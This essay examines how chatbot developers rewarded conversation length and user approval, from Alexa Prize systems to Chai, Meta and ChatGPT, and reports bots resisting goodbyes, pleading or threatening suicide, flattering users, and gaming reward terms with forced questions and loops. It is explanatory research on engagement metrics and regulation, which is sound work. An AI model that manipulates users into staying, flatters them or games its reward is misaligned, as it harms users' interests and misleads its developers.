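### Giving every reply the same credit

Credit assignment means working out which action in a long sequence led to the final result. Heriot-Watt's team simplified this by giving every reply in a conversation the same credit.

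Suppose a user talks to Alana for 80 utterances. Alana tells a fact about otters that makes the user laugh, later mistakes "Lima" for "llama", and finally makes a remark about taxes that is so dull the user leaves. All three replies get a target of 0.8. If another user laughs at the same otter fact but leaves after 10 utterances because dinner is ready, the fact gets a target of 0.1.

The team expected such errors to cancel out over many conversations. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average target of similar examples. If the otter fact appears in 300 conversations with a target of 0.8 and 100 with a target of 0.1, its score should approach:

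(300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.1) / 400 = 0.625

If the remark about taxes appears in 100 long conversations and 300 short ones, its score should approach 0.275. The ranker would then rank the reply about otters higher, although nobody had judged either reply.

Even with more data, replies that happen to go to talkative users look good, and so do replies that Alana gives only late in a conversation, because short conversations never reach them. The team could have judged late replies more fairly by using the number of remaining turns as the target. The remark about taxes in the 80-utterance conversation would then have received almost no credit, because the user left straight after it.

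If the team had kept the longest 5% of conversations, training on length would have treated Alana's failures to understand users who kept repeating themselves as examples of good replies. The team also removed very short conversations, and the two groups together made up about 14% of the data. The upper cut-off must have removed some long conversations that people enjoyed, and it left in any frustrating ones that were slightly shorter.

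### What the test on users' praise measured

To test the rankers, the team searched the logs for replies that users had praised with phrases such as "gee thanks" or "you're funny". It paired each one with a reply chosen at random from the whole dataset, which gave 24,982 pairs. The table shows how often each ranker put the praised reply first, a measure called precision at rank 1. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

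| Ranker | Trained on length | Trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.824 | 0.847 |
| Linear model | 0.742 | 0.773 |
| Dual encoder, a design made for task-oriented dialogue | 0.365 | 0.584 |

With equal amounts of data, the neural network did slightly better when trained on ratings than on length, by 0.023, or about 575 pairs. But Shalyminov and colleagues had roughly twice as many conversations with a known length as with a rating. When they increased the training data for length to as many as a million examples, the score rose to 0.87. They conclude that developers no longer need expensive ratings to train such a ranker.

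The result shows that the ranker had learned to recognise replies that fitted the conversation, but the test was easy because a random reply usually has nothing to do with what the user has just said.

The test could not have shown whether a ranker would rank manipulative replies highly. Suppose a user says she has to get up early, and the candidates are "Sleep well" and "Please don't leave me alone". The test never offered the ranker a choice like this. It might have paired "Sleep well" with an unrelated fact about volcanoes, and a ranker that would have put the plea first could still have chosen correctly. If a user had said the plea was funny, the test would have counted it as the right answer.

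Heriot-Watt used handcrafted, linear and the neural rankers in its live system during the contest, but Shalyminov and colleagues report no A/B test of whether training on length made conversations longer or whether users liked them more. The evidence for the method comes entirely from ranking recorded replies.

### Rewarding replies that are easy to answer

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues used a network that composed its own replies. They had first trained it on film subtitles to predict the next line of dialogue. Such networks often answer "I don't know", which fits almost any message but gives the other person little to respond to.

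The researchers made two copies of the network talk to each other and rewarded each reply for three qualities:

r = 0.25 r<sub>1</sub> + 0.25 r<sub>2</sub> + 0.5 r<sub>3</sub>

- r<sub>1</sub> is ease of answering. The researchers listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and calculated how likely the original network was to give them in answer to the new reply. The less likely they were, the higher the reward.
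- r<sub>2</sub> is new information. It falls when a copy's reply has nearly the same meaning as its own previous one.
- r<sub>3</sub> is coherence. It rises when the reply is probable given the preceding lines, and when the preceding line is probable given the reply.

This formula does not include conversation length. Gao and colleagues explain that the first term was meant to keep users engaged, because a turn that invites "I don't know" may end the conversation. The idea resembles XiaoIce's practice of giving the lowest grade to replies likely to end a conversation. Jianfeng Gao, one of XiaoIce's developers, also worked on the 2016 study.

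Li and colleagues evaluated the result by conversation length. Starting from 1,000 opening messages, they counted how many utterances the two copies exchanged before one gave a dull response or largely repeated itself.

| Version of the network | Average utterances |
|---|---|
| Trained to predict the next line | 2.68 |
| Trained for coherence as well | 3.40 |
| Trained with the full reward | 4.48 |

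The full reward made the simulated dialogues, in which no person took part, about two-thirds longer than those of the original network. They still averaged only 4.48 utterances, little more than two conversation-turns. The comparison also favoured the full reward, because it discouraged dullness and repetition, and the researchers ended a dialogue at the first sign of either.

Human judges gave better evidence of an improvement. They compared 200 pairs of simulated conversations, each five utterances long, and preferred the fully trained version in 72% of cases and the version trained for coherence in 12%. When they saw only single replies, they favored the fully trained version by just 40% to 36%. The reward seems to have improved conversations as a whole without improving each reply.

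The trained network also tended to end its replies with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Sometimes the two copies got stuck in a loop, repeatedly asking each other's name and age. The penalty for repetition compared each reply only with the same speaker's previous one, so alternating between two questions avoided it. The loop could also avoid triggering the rule for ending a dialogue and count as extra length. Li and colleagues limited dialogues to fewer than eight utterances to reduce this risk.

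Heriot-Watt later included dullness, new information and coherence among the measures in its handcrafted ranker. The ranker scored 0.478 on the test of users' praise, slightly worse than guessing. These three measures had helped two copies of a network avoid getting stuck, but they were evidently not enough to identify what Alexa users liked.

### MILABOT's rewards and its conversation lengths

MILABOT was the University of Montreal's entry in the 2017 Alexa Prize. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes its 22 response models, each of which could propose a reply. Some were designed to keep the user talking. One replied in the style of ELIZA, mostly with personal questions, and another chose from 40 hand-written opening questions. The learned policy could only select among the proposed replies.

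The team first trained the policy on almost 200,000 labels from crowd workers, who had graded candidate replies from 1 to 5. The workers graded generic replies too highly, which can be acceptable once but tiresome when repeated. The team therefore lowered the top grade for four models that produced many such replies.

It then tried several kinds of further training. In one version, the policy learned from recorded conversations and the ratings users had given them. If R is the user's rating and T is the number of turns, the reward for a reply was:

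r = R / T, or 0 if the user's next message was negative

Dividing the rating by T meant that a longer conversation earned no extra reward in total, and each reply in it earned less. With a rating of 4, a reply earned 0.4 in a conversation of 10 turns but 0.1 in one of 40 turns.

In another version, the policy was trained on simulated conversations built from recorded ones. Each reply earned between −2 and 2 points, depending on the grade a crowd worker would probably have given it. The trained policy averaged −0.15 points per reply in simulation, so additional turns tended to lower its total.

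Neither version was directly trained to prolong a conversation. The table shows the results of the team's A/B test comparing them with simpler policies, with about 200 users per policy. Serban and colleagues count single utterances, so the table gives half their figures.

| How the policy chose replies | User rating | Conversation-turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 | 15.9 |
| Crowd workers' labels only | 2.80 | 17.5 |
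| Labels, then users' ratings | 2.86 | 18.8 |
| Labels, then simulated conversations | 3.15 | 15.1 |

The policy trained on ratings had the longest conversations, but users rated it no higher than the hand-written rule. The policy with the best rating had the shortest conversations of the four. The differences in length were small compared with the margins of error, and they did not persist in a third test later that August, when the policy trained in simulation had the longer conversations (16.8 turns to 15.5) and the two ratings were almost equal.

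Serban and colleagues suggest that MILABOT's high number of turns probably made it the most engaging bot in the contest. But the hand-written rule had already reached 15.9 turns, so reinforcement learning can explain little of that high number. The policy trained on ratings also relied heavily on generic template replies, which the researchers describe as a cautious strategy. They suspect that some of its long conversations came from frustrated users who repeated a question, hoping for a better answer.

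MILABOT's ratings also cast doubt on Heriot-Watt's decision to treat short conversations as bad examples. Under all six policies in the first test, users gave higher average ratings to conversations of fewer than 10 utterances than to those of 10 to 19. For the best-rated policy, the averages were 3.46 and 2.60. Each average comes from only 30 to 70 ratings, and many dissatisfied users probably left without giving one. Still, some people seem to have been content with a short conversation.

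### Putting length into the reward

The clearest attempt to teach a chatbot to write replies that prolonged conversations came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) wanted a chatbot to learn from how people reacted to it, since users seldom pressed the buttons for liking or disliking a reply. They collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies from conversations with more than 40 chatbots and used them to train a network that chose each word of its reply from a vocabulary of 20,000.

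Rounded to three decimal places, the reward was:

r = 0.157 × question + 0.153 × laughter + 0.148 × words from the user + 0.142 × sentiment + 0.142 × improvement in sentiment + 0.138 × similarity to the user's message + 0.120 × conversation length

Conversation length had the smallest weight, at 12% of the total. The researchers took the idea of using length from the XiaoIce paper. They describe XiaoIce as having learned from examples rather than by reinforcement learning, which supports the view that XiaoIce never trained a policy with turn counts as a reward.

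Unlike Heriot-Watt's team, they did not give every reply the same credit. In a conversation of N turns, the published formula for the reply at turn n is:

length reward = γ<sup>N − n</sup> × N, with γ = 0.5

This approach treats the conversation's length as a reward given at the end and halves it for every turn between the reply and the end. Such discounting is normal in reinforcement learning because an action usually has less influence on distant events. But a discount this steep perversely reduces a reply's reward with each extra turn that follows it. The reply at turn 9 earns 5 points if the conversation ends at turn 10, 1.5 if it ends at turn 12 and about 0.01 if it ends at turn 20.

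The formula does favour long conversations among replies equally close to the end. The second-to-last reply earns 10 points in a 20-turn conversation and 5 in a 10-turn one. A network could therefore learn to imitate the closing stages of long conversations, which might include many goodbyes. With a milder discount of 0.99, the reply at turn 9 would earn 9.9 points in the 10-turn conversation and 17.9 in the 20-turn one, which is closer to what the researchers seem to have intended.

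Jaques and colleagues also trained one version on the length reward alone. Crowd workers rated its quality at 2.20 out of 7, third among eight versions each trained on a single reward. The version rewarded for positive sentiment in users' replies came first, with 2.47. The researchers did not publish the length version's average number of turns before or after training. These averages would have been hard to interpret because the testers were paid and had to stay for at least three turns.

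The team did see a model exploit another part of the reward, the question term, which gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark. A network trained only to maximise the combined reward learned to put a question, such as "where did you say to me?", in every message and to use all 30 words or punctuation marks it was allowed.

To prevent this, the researchers penalised the network for departing from ordinary language. They used the network as it was before reinforcement learning as a reference and maximised:

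expected reward / c − KL(new network, reference)

KL divergence measures how far the new network's word choices have moved from the reference, and c sets the weight of the reward relative to that penalty. With the penalty, the chatbot wrote plausible sentences and became noticeably more cheerful, polite and supportive. Jaques and colleagues think this change happened because such language had drawn positive reactions in the recorded conversations.

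### Why the MIT team dropped length

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) returned to the problem in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, using more than 45,000 pairs of messages and replies. They checked which rewards were higher for replies that users had marked as good. The length reward was not higher for these replies, and they left it out of the new combined reward. They kept a reward for asking questions and added penalties for repetition.

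This is stronger evidence against the published length formula than against conversation length as an objective. The formula gave most of its points to replies near the end of a conversation, so it could have given a low score to a reply that users liked and that kept them talking for another 15 turns.

In the 2020 study, the network's quality score was 3.11 before reinforcement learning and 2.20 after training on conversation length. The decline was not specific to length, since all eight versions trained on a single reward scored below 2.5. Jaques and colleagues found that their trained chatbots repeated themselves more, and they suggest that the chatbots had learned a narrow range of conversations from the small dataset.

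### How much pressure length exerted

Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes a system towards a target, including in ways its developers did not intend. It depends on how directly the target is used in training and how much the model's behaviour can change.

Most of these models had little freedom. MILABOT's policy could choose among at most 22 proposals, while a network that writes 30 words from a vocabulary of 20,000 could produce about 10<sup>129</sup> different messages, nearly all of them nonsense. MILABOT's team also limited which weights reinforcement learning could change, to avoid fitting the policy too closely to a small amount of data. In the version trained in simulation, reinforcement learning adjusted about 25 of the policy network's roughly 740,000 weights, judging by the published layer sizes.

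Choosing among existing replies can still change a chatbot's behaviour considerably. Suppose each of 22 candidate replies has an independent 2% chance of being a plea to stay. A policy that chose at random would send a plea in 2% of its replies, while one that chose a plea whenever one was available would do so in 36% (1 − 0.98<sup>22</sup>). Selection can therefore make a rare kind of reply common, but only if a person or component has supplied replies of that kind.

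Heriot-Watt trained its chatbot most directly for long conversations, because length was its ranker's only training signal. The ranker learned from many real conversations, but it did not test replies on users to see which kept them talking longest. The replies it chose from came largely from news, Wikipedia and hand-written rules, so probably few of them pleaded with users to stay.

The MIT chatbot had far more freedom, but length made up only 12% of its main reward. It learned from a small, fixed set of conversations, and the penalty kept its language close to the original. The learning algorithm also halved the value of future rewards at every step, so rewards many turns ahead had little influence on what the network learned. Even simpler goals that depended on users proved difficult, as the version trained to draw more words from people was not the best at doing so with new testers.

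None of these experiments shows that training a model on length made conversations with real people longer. XiaoIce's conversations did get longer, but length influenced that system mainly through the features engineers chose and the grades people gave its replies. In this period, systems mostly used length to choose among existing replies and seldom to generate new ones. No published system combined a strong reward for length, the freedom to compose any reply, and many live users to learn from.

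## What carried over to chatbots and assistants built on large language models

Chai Research ran the closest successor to the earlier experiments with conversation length. Its companion app, in which people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, had millions of daily users and used a large language model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a second model to predict whether users would keep talking, and used its predictions to choose replies.

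### Chai's experiment

Chai measured "mean conversation length", which is the same measure as Microsoft's CPS. Irvine and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2018 survey among earlier evaluation methods, so the measure has a documented link to XiaoIce.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. GPT-J generated four replies to each message. A smaller network, the reward model, used the recent conversation to estimate the probability that users would find each reply engaging, and the app sent the one with the highest estimate. XiaoIce and Alana, by contrast, had chosen mainly among stored and hand-written replies.

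The reward model learned from what users had done after earlier replies. Chai tried three kinds of label:

- Continuation: a reply counted as good if the user sent at least a certain number of further messages. Two worked best, so in a 20-turn conversation the first 18 replies were good and the last two were bad.
- Retry: a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
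- Rating: a reply counted as good if the user gave it enough stars out of four. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies.

Heriot-Watt's team had given every reply in a conversation with Alana the same label. Chai penalized only the replies just before the user left, using a continuation label. This makes more sense, but it still penalized those replies when the user left for an unrelated reason, such as catching a bus.

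In A/B tests lasting about twelve hours, the continuation label lengthened conversations by up to about 50%, and the gain grew with more training data. Ratings were less useful. Users gave 84% of the rated replies the full four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on length. Length also depended on factors other than the replies, and conversations became 3% shorter when Chai added a one-second delay.

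The most informative test lasted 30 days. Chai assigned new users to one of three reward models or to GPT-J without one. The table shows the changes relative to GPT-J alone.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users regenerated | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
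| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on user retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, but the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could be due to chance. Avoiding replies that users disliked seems to have mattered more for retention than prolonging the session.

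Whether the continuation model or the retry model looks better depends on whether the company counts turns or returning users. If returning users held the same number of sessions in every group, total turns on day 30 would be about 39% higher with the continuation model (1.236 × 1.121) and 29% higher with the retry model (1.036 × 1.247), even though the retry model brought back more users. The combined model does best on both measures, with 52% more turns and 30% more users.

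According to the abstract, an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a more than 30% rise in retention. The model behind that retention figure lengthened conversations by only 16.8% in the same test. The preprint is also unfinished and has an X in place of several numbers.

Chai continued to judge its bots this way. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) proposed a blend of chat models as a cheaper alternative to a very large one and compared the candidates by engagement and retention in A/B tests. Chai had left GPT-J's weights unchanged in the 2023 experiment, but Irvine and colleagues regarded choosing among its replies as a first step towards training the chatbot itself on users' reactions. Meta later published an experiment with such training, using heart reactions instead of conversation length.

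### Replies to a goodbye

XiaoIce sometimes answered a goodnight with an objection or a new question. A newer bot trained on Chai's continuation label could learn to do the same. If a user writes "good night" and leaves after the bot's reply, even a kind "sleep well" counts as bad because it was the last reply of the session. A reply that gets two more messages out of the user counts as good. This follows from the label's definition, but Irvine and colleagues did not test how their bot handled goodbyes.

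De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether six apps, including Chai's, used emotional manipulation to keep users who said goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a bot and then sending a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then judged whether the bots' answers, 200 from each app, were manipulative in this way.

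Manipulation appeared in 59% of the answers from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. A sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, produced none.

The researchers defined manipulation broadly. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say harmlessly. Excluding that category, at least 24.6% of the five apps' answers used another tactic, such as claiming to need the user or ignoring the goodbye. About 5% used the language of physical restraint.

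De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of real conversations with Flourish and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If the five apps' users said goodbye about as often, manipulative answers to goodbyes would affect roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, so the most engaged users would encounter these answers most often.

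The researchers tested whether such answers work by having 1,161 people talk to a GPT-4 bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot gave one of six prepared answers, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Bot's answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
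|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the neutral one, but not because people enjoyed them. The promise of one more thing made people curious, and the more forceful answers provoked irritated replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Replies such as "You can't stop me" would count as engagement if it were measured by the number of turns.

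The experiment probably overstates how well these tactics overcome a real wish to leave. The participants had to say goodbye after 15 minutes, and many may have had nowhere else to be. Even the most effective answer added less than a minute and a half.

The last column is relevant to Microsoft's argument that tricks to lengthen a conversation eventually drive users away. Grabbing the user's arm or pleading might well do so. But the promise of one more thing kept people talking longest, and readers said they were no more inclined to quit over it than over a neutral farewell. If they would act as they said, a company looking only at turn counts and retention rates would see no reason to avoid that tactic.

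Chatbots from before and after large language models have resisted goodbyes, but nobody has shown that training for longer conversations caused this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from optimization, the developers' instructions or further training. Chai has a published history of training on conversation length, yet its bots resisted least often among the five apps. It may have changed its methods by 2025, however. Some of the apps also host millions of characters, many written by users, and a character written as a jealous lover will object to goodbyes even if the company doesn't measure conversation length.

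This behaviour can become more extreme in a longer relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The bots repeatedly coaxed users into continuing and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships, so the study cannot show how common this is. They also mention Nika AI, an app whose companions write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation has passed fifty exchanges. XiaoIce's later owners had similarly rewarded users for chatting, with points and virtual holidays.

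De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), researchers using a set of tests called DarkBench found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. That figure covers many kinds of manipulation, though, and doesn't measure how often an assistant tries to keep users talking after they say goodbye.

### Return visits as the measure

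Microsoft tracked active users as well as CPS, but gave CPS priority in its papers. OpenAI reversed that emphasis for ChatGPT. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, adding, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that they found ChatGPT useful enough to come back to.

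Whether users come back is better evidence of a chatbot's value than how long they stay in a conversation. A person who returns the next day has had time to reconsider, and a bot that wastes its users' time is likely to lose some of them. But people also return out of habit or dependence, so a retention metric counts someone who asks every night for reassurance about the same worry as a success. It also counts a user as lost if they sort out a tax problem in one sitting and need no more help until next year.

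*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company used return rates. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company began to track usage closely in early 2023 and that some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

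That month OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep the conversation going and flattered users too readily. OpenAI released HH anyway on 25 April, but withdrew the update two days later because of complaints about flattery.

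In this case, the bot with the higher return rate also tried to prolong conversations. People who judged the model's manner noticed the problem, which the A/B test did not reveal. XiaoIce's A/B tests had the same limitation, since they could show that people used a version more but not why.

In its August statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model too agreeable and said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company wanted "healthy engagement" and built ChatGPT to help users reach their goals. She defended return visits as a measure in almost the same words as the statement.

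Commercial pressure on that measure then increased. Four employees described an October message in which Turley declared a "Code Orange" and warned that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company could meet such a goal with shorter sessions, but the goal gives it a reason to want people to return even when they have nothing to finish.

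Return visits have therefore become a documented metric for ChatGPT, but developers of companion apps still pursue engagement within the chat. In a 2024 paper, Chai called engagement its main objective and retention the industry standard.

### When users' approval and their interests diverge

Quizzes had pleased Alexa users without serving Amazon's research. A language model trained on user approval could do much more to please users without serving its developer's goals, because it can change how it writes every sentence. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to train on approval at Meta, whose chatbot lets users mark a message with a heart.

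Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a message would get a heart. They used it, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a version of Llama, Meta's language model. In each round Llama wrote four replies to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored highest. A penalty kept it from changing too much from the original model. The helpfulness and safety objectives had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

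In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the higher one. The model's tone became noticeably more cheerful. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without hearts, and the drop in helpfulness was larger with the higher weight. These results contradict the introduction, where Han and colleagues say the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

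When the reward gave too much weight to hearts, the model began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note, so a model rewarded for hearts learned to sound as if the conversation was ending. A reward for length can push the same kind of model the other way, toward resisting a goodbye, and neither reward has much to do with whether the user got what they needed.

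Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to stay. Users whose share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But the 28% gain amounted to only about 0.03 percentage points in the average share. Even if hearts caused people to return, that would raise the odds by about 0.02%, so the experiment provides no evidence that the friendlier model kept more users. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is hard to predict from a model's responses, which helps explain why a company might use retention to compare versions but train on a quicker signal.

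HH had a similar flaw. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, and users liked flattery. The company later said it had changed how it uses feedback.

In these cases, approval diverged from helpfulness and good judgement, as assessed by Meta's reward models and OpenAI's staff. Those assessments didn't directly measure users' interests, such as their health or relationships. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people who were already lonely or unwell may have used ChatGPT more. No study of XiaoIce or the Alexa Prize had followed users' wellbeing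 in this way.

OpenAI has also published an estimate of how many users may be emotionally attached to its chatbot, which Microsoft never did for XiaoIce. In a sample taken after August 2025, 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had.

Attachment and length also go together in the chats of people who came to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied conversations in which chatbots and users built up false beliefs. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also tended to last longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The romantic messages may not have caused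 the extra length, because a user who was already infatuated would both say so and keep writing. But a team that rewarded length in such data would also reward the romantic messages.

### Limits on long sessions

Microsoft announced a 30-minute limit for XiaoIce but never showed that the limit interrupted anyone. A company that earns more from longer use has little reason to enforce such a limit, so one might expect effective limits to come from governments.

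OpenAI is a partial exception. In August 2025 it added reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, asking users whether it was a good time for a break. In the example it published, the user could choose between "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company did not say how long a session must be to trigger the reminder or how many people stop when they see it.

China has since made reminders compulsory. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five government agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover what Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, calls "emotional interaction services", and make providers liable if they don't comply.

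Just Security summarises the main duties. A service must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or their real relationships suffer. It also forbids emotional manipulation that pushes users into decisions against their own interests. Article 10 requires warnings about overdependence. Providers must give minors a special mode with time limits and alerts to guardians, and may not offer them virtual partners or relatives.

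For adults, the two-hour rule is a reminder, not a limit, and it comes late. At about a minute per turn, the pace of one published XiaoIce chat, two hours is roughly 120 turns, five times XiaoIce's average session. The rule's effect will depend on how long a pause must be to reset the clock, a question that also makes a "session" hard to define. Microsoft's half-hour limit was stricter as written.

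Other provisions could matter more to ordinary users. In the farewell study, the bots tried to keep people after only four exchanges, long before any reminder would appear. Article 19 requires a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. An earlier draft also said that companion services must not trap users through design, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains. But a convenient exit does not stop a bot from saying it has one more thing to tell the user. Regulators would have to decide whether staying for another minute and a half is a decision against the user's own interests, which is the test in Article 8.

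The rules are clearer about honesty, requiring providers to tell every user directly that they are talking to an AI. XiaoIce's "you'll know it after chatting with me more" would not meet this requirement.

### What differs from the earlier systems

Similar behaviour in two periods does not prove a shared cause. The table separates what the sources document from what is only a resemblance.

| Earlier system | Later system | Documented | Only an analogy |
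|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce's CPS | Chai's mean conversation length | The calculation is the same, and Chai's researchers cite Microsoft's survey | – |
| Alana's ranker | Chai's reward model | Both learned from conversation length in real logs | That Chai took the idea from Alana |
| XiaoIce's replies to goodnights | Companion apps' replies to goodbyes | Some bots in both periods resisted | That a reward for length caused the resistance |
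| XiaoIce's active users | ChatGPT's return rates | Both companies used such figures in A/B tests | That the figures carried the same weight in decisions |
| XiaoIce's 30-minute limit | China's two-hour reminder | Both were meant to interrupt long use | That either reduces dependence |

The largest technical difference is how far training can change what a bot says. Suppose 2% of a model's replies to a goodbye are pleas to stay, and a reward model always scores a plea above other replies. If an app picks the best of four replies, as Chai's did, it sends a plea in 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup> = 7.8% of cases. That share stays constant because the language model does not change. Now suppose the developers train the model to imitate the chosen replies, then pick the best of four again and repeat. The share of pleas rises to 7.8% after one round, 27.6% after two, 72.5% after three and 99.4% after four.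 Real training is slower, because other rewards and a penalty like Meta's limit how much the model changes, but it can still turn a rare reply into the usual one without anyone having written it.

Memory makes a smaller difference than one might expect. XiaoIce and Athena already stored details about their users. A language model can make more use of these details because it can write a new sentence about the user's sister or job interview. Yet the bots in the farewell study tried to keep new users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues also found, in another experiment, that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. A personal history could make a plea more effective, but they did not test that.

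Assistants are also meant to help with tasks, which XiaoIce mostly was not. People ask ChatGPT to explain lab results or help with a difficult conversation at work, and for these tasks a good answer in two turns is usually better than the same answer in eight. OpenAI says its agent can book an appointment without the user being in the app. Under Microsoft's 2018 scheme, such work would count as task completion, not social chat.

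The same person may use an assistant to fix a spreadsheet in the afternoon and to keep them company at midnight. A short session could be a success in the first case and a disappointment in the second, so no single length target suits both. OpenAI's stated test, whether people leave having done what they came for, would suit both if the company could tell what each person came for, but its statement does not explain how it measures this. Return visits are much easier to count, which is also what first made counting turns attractive.
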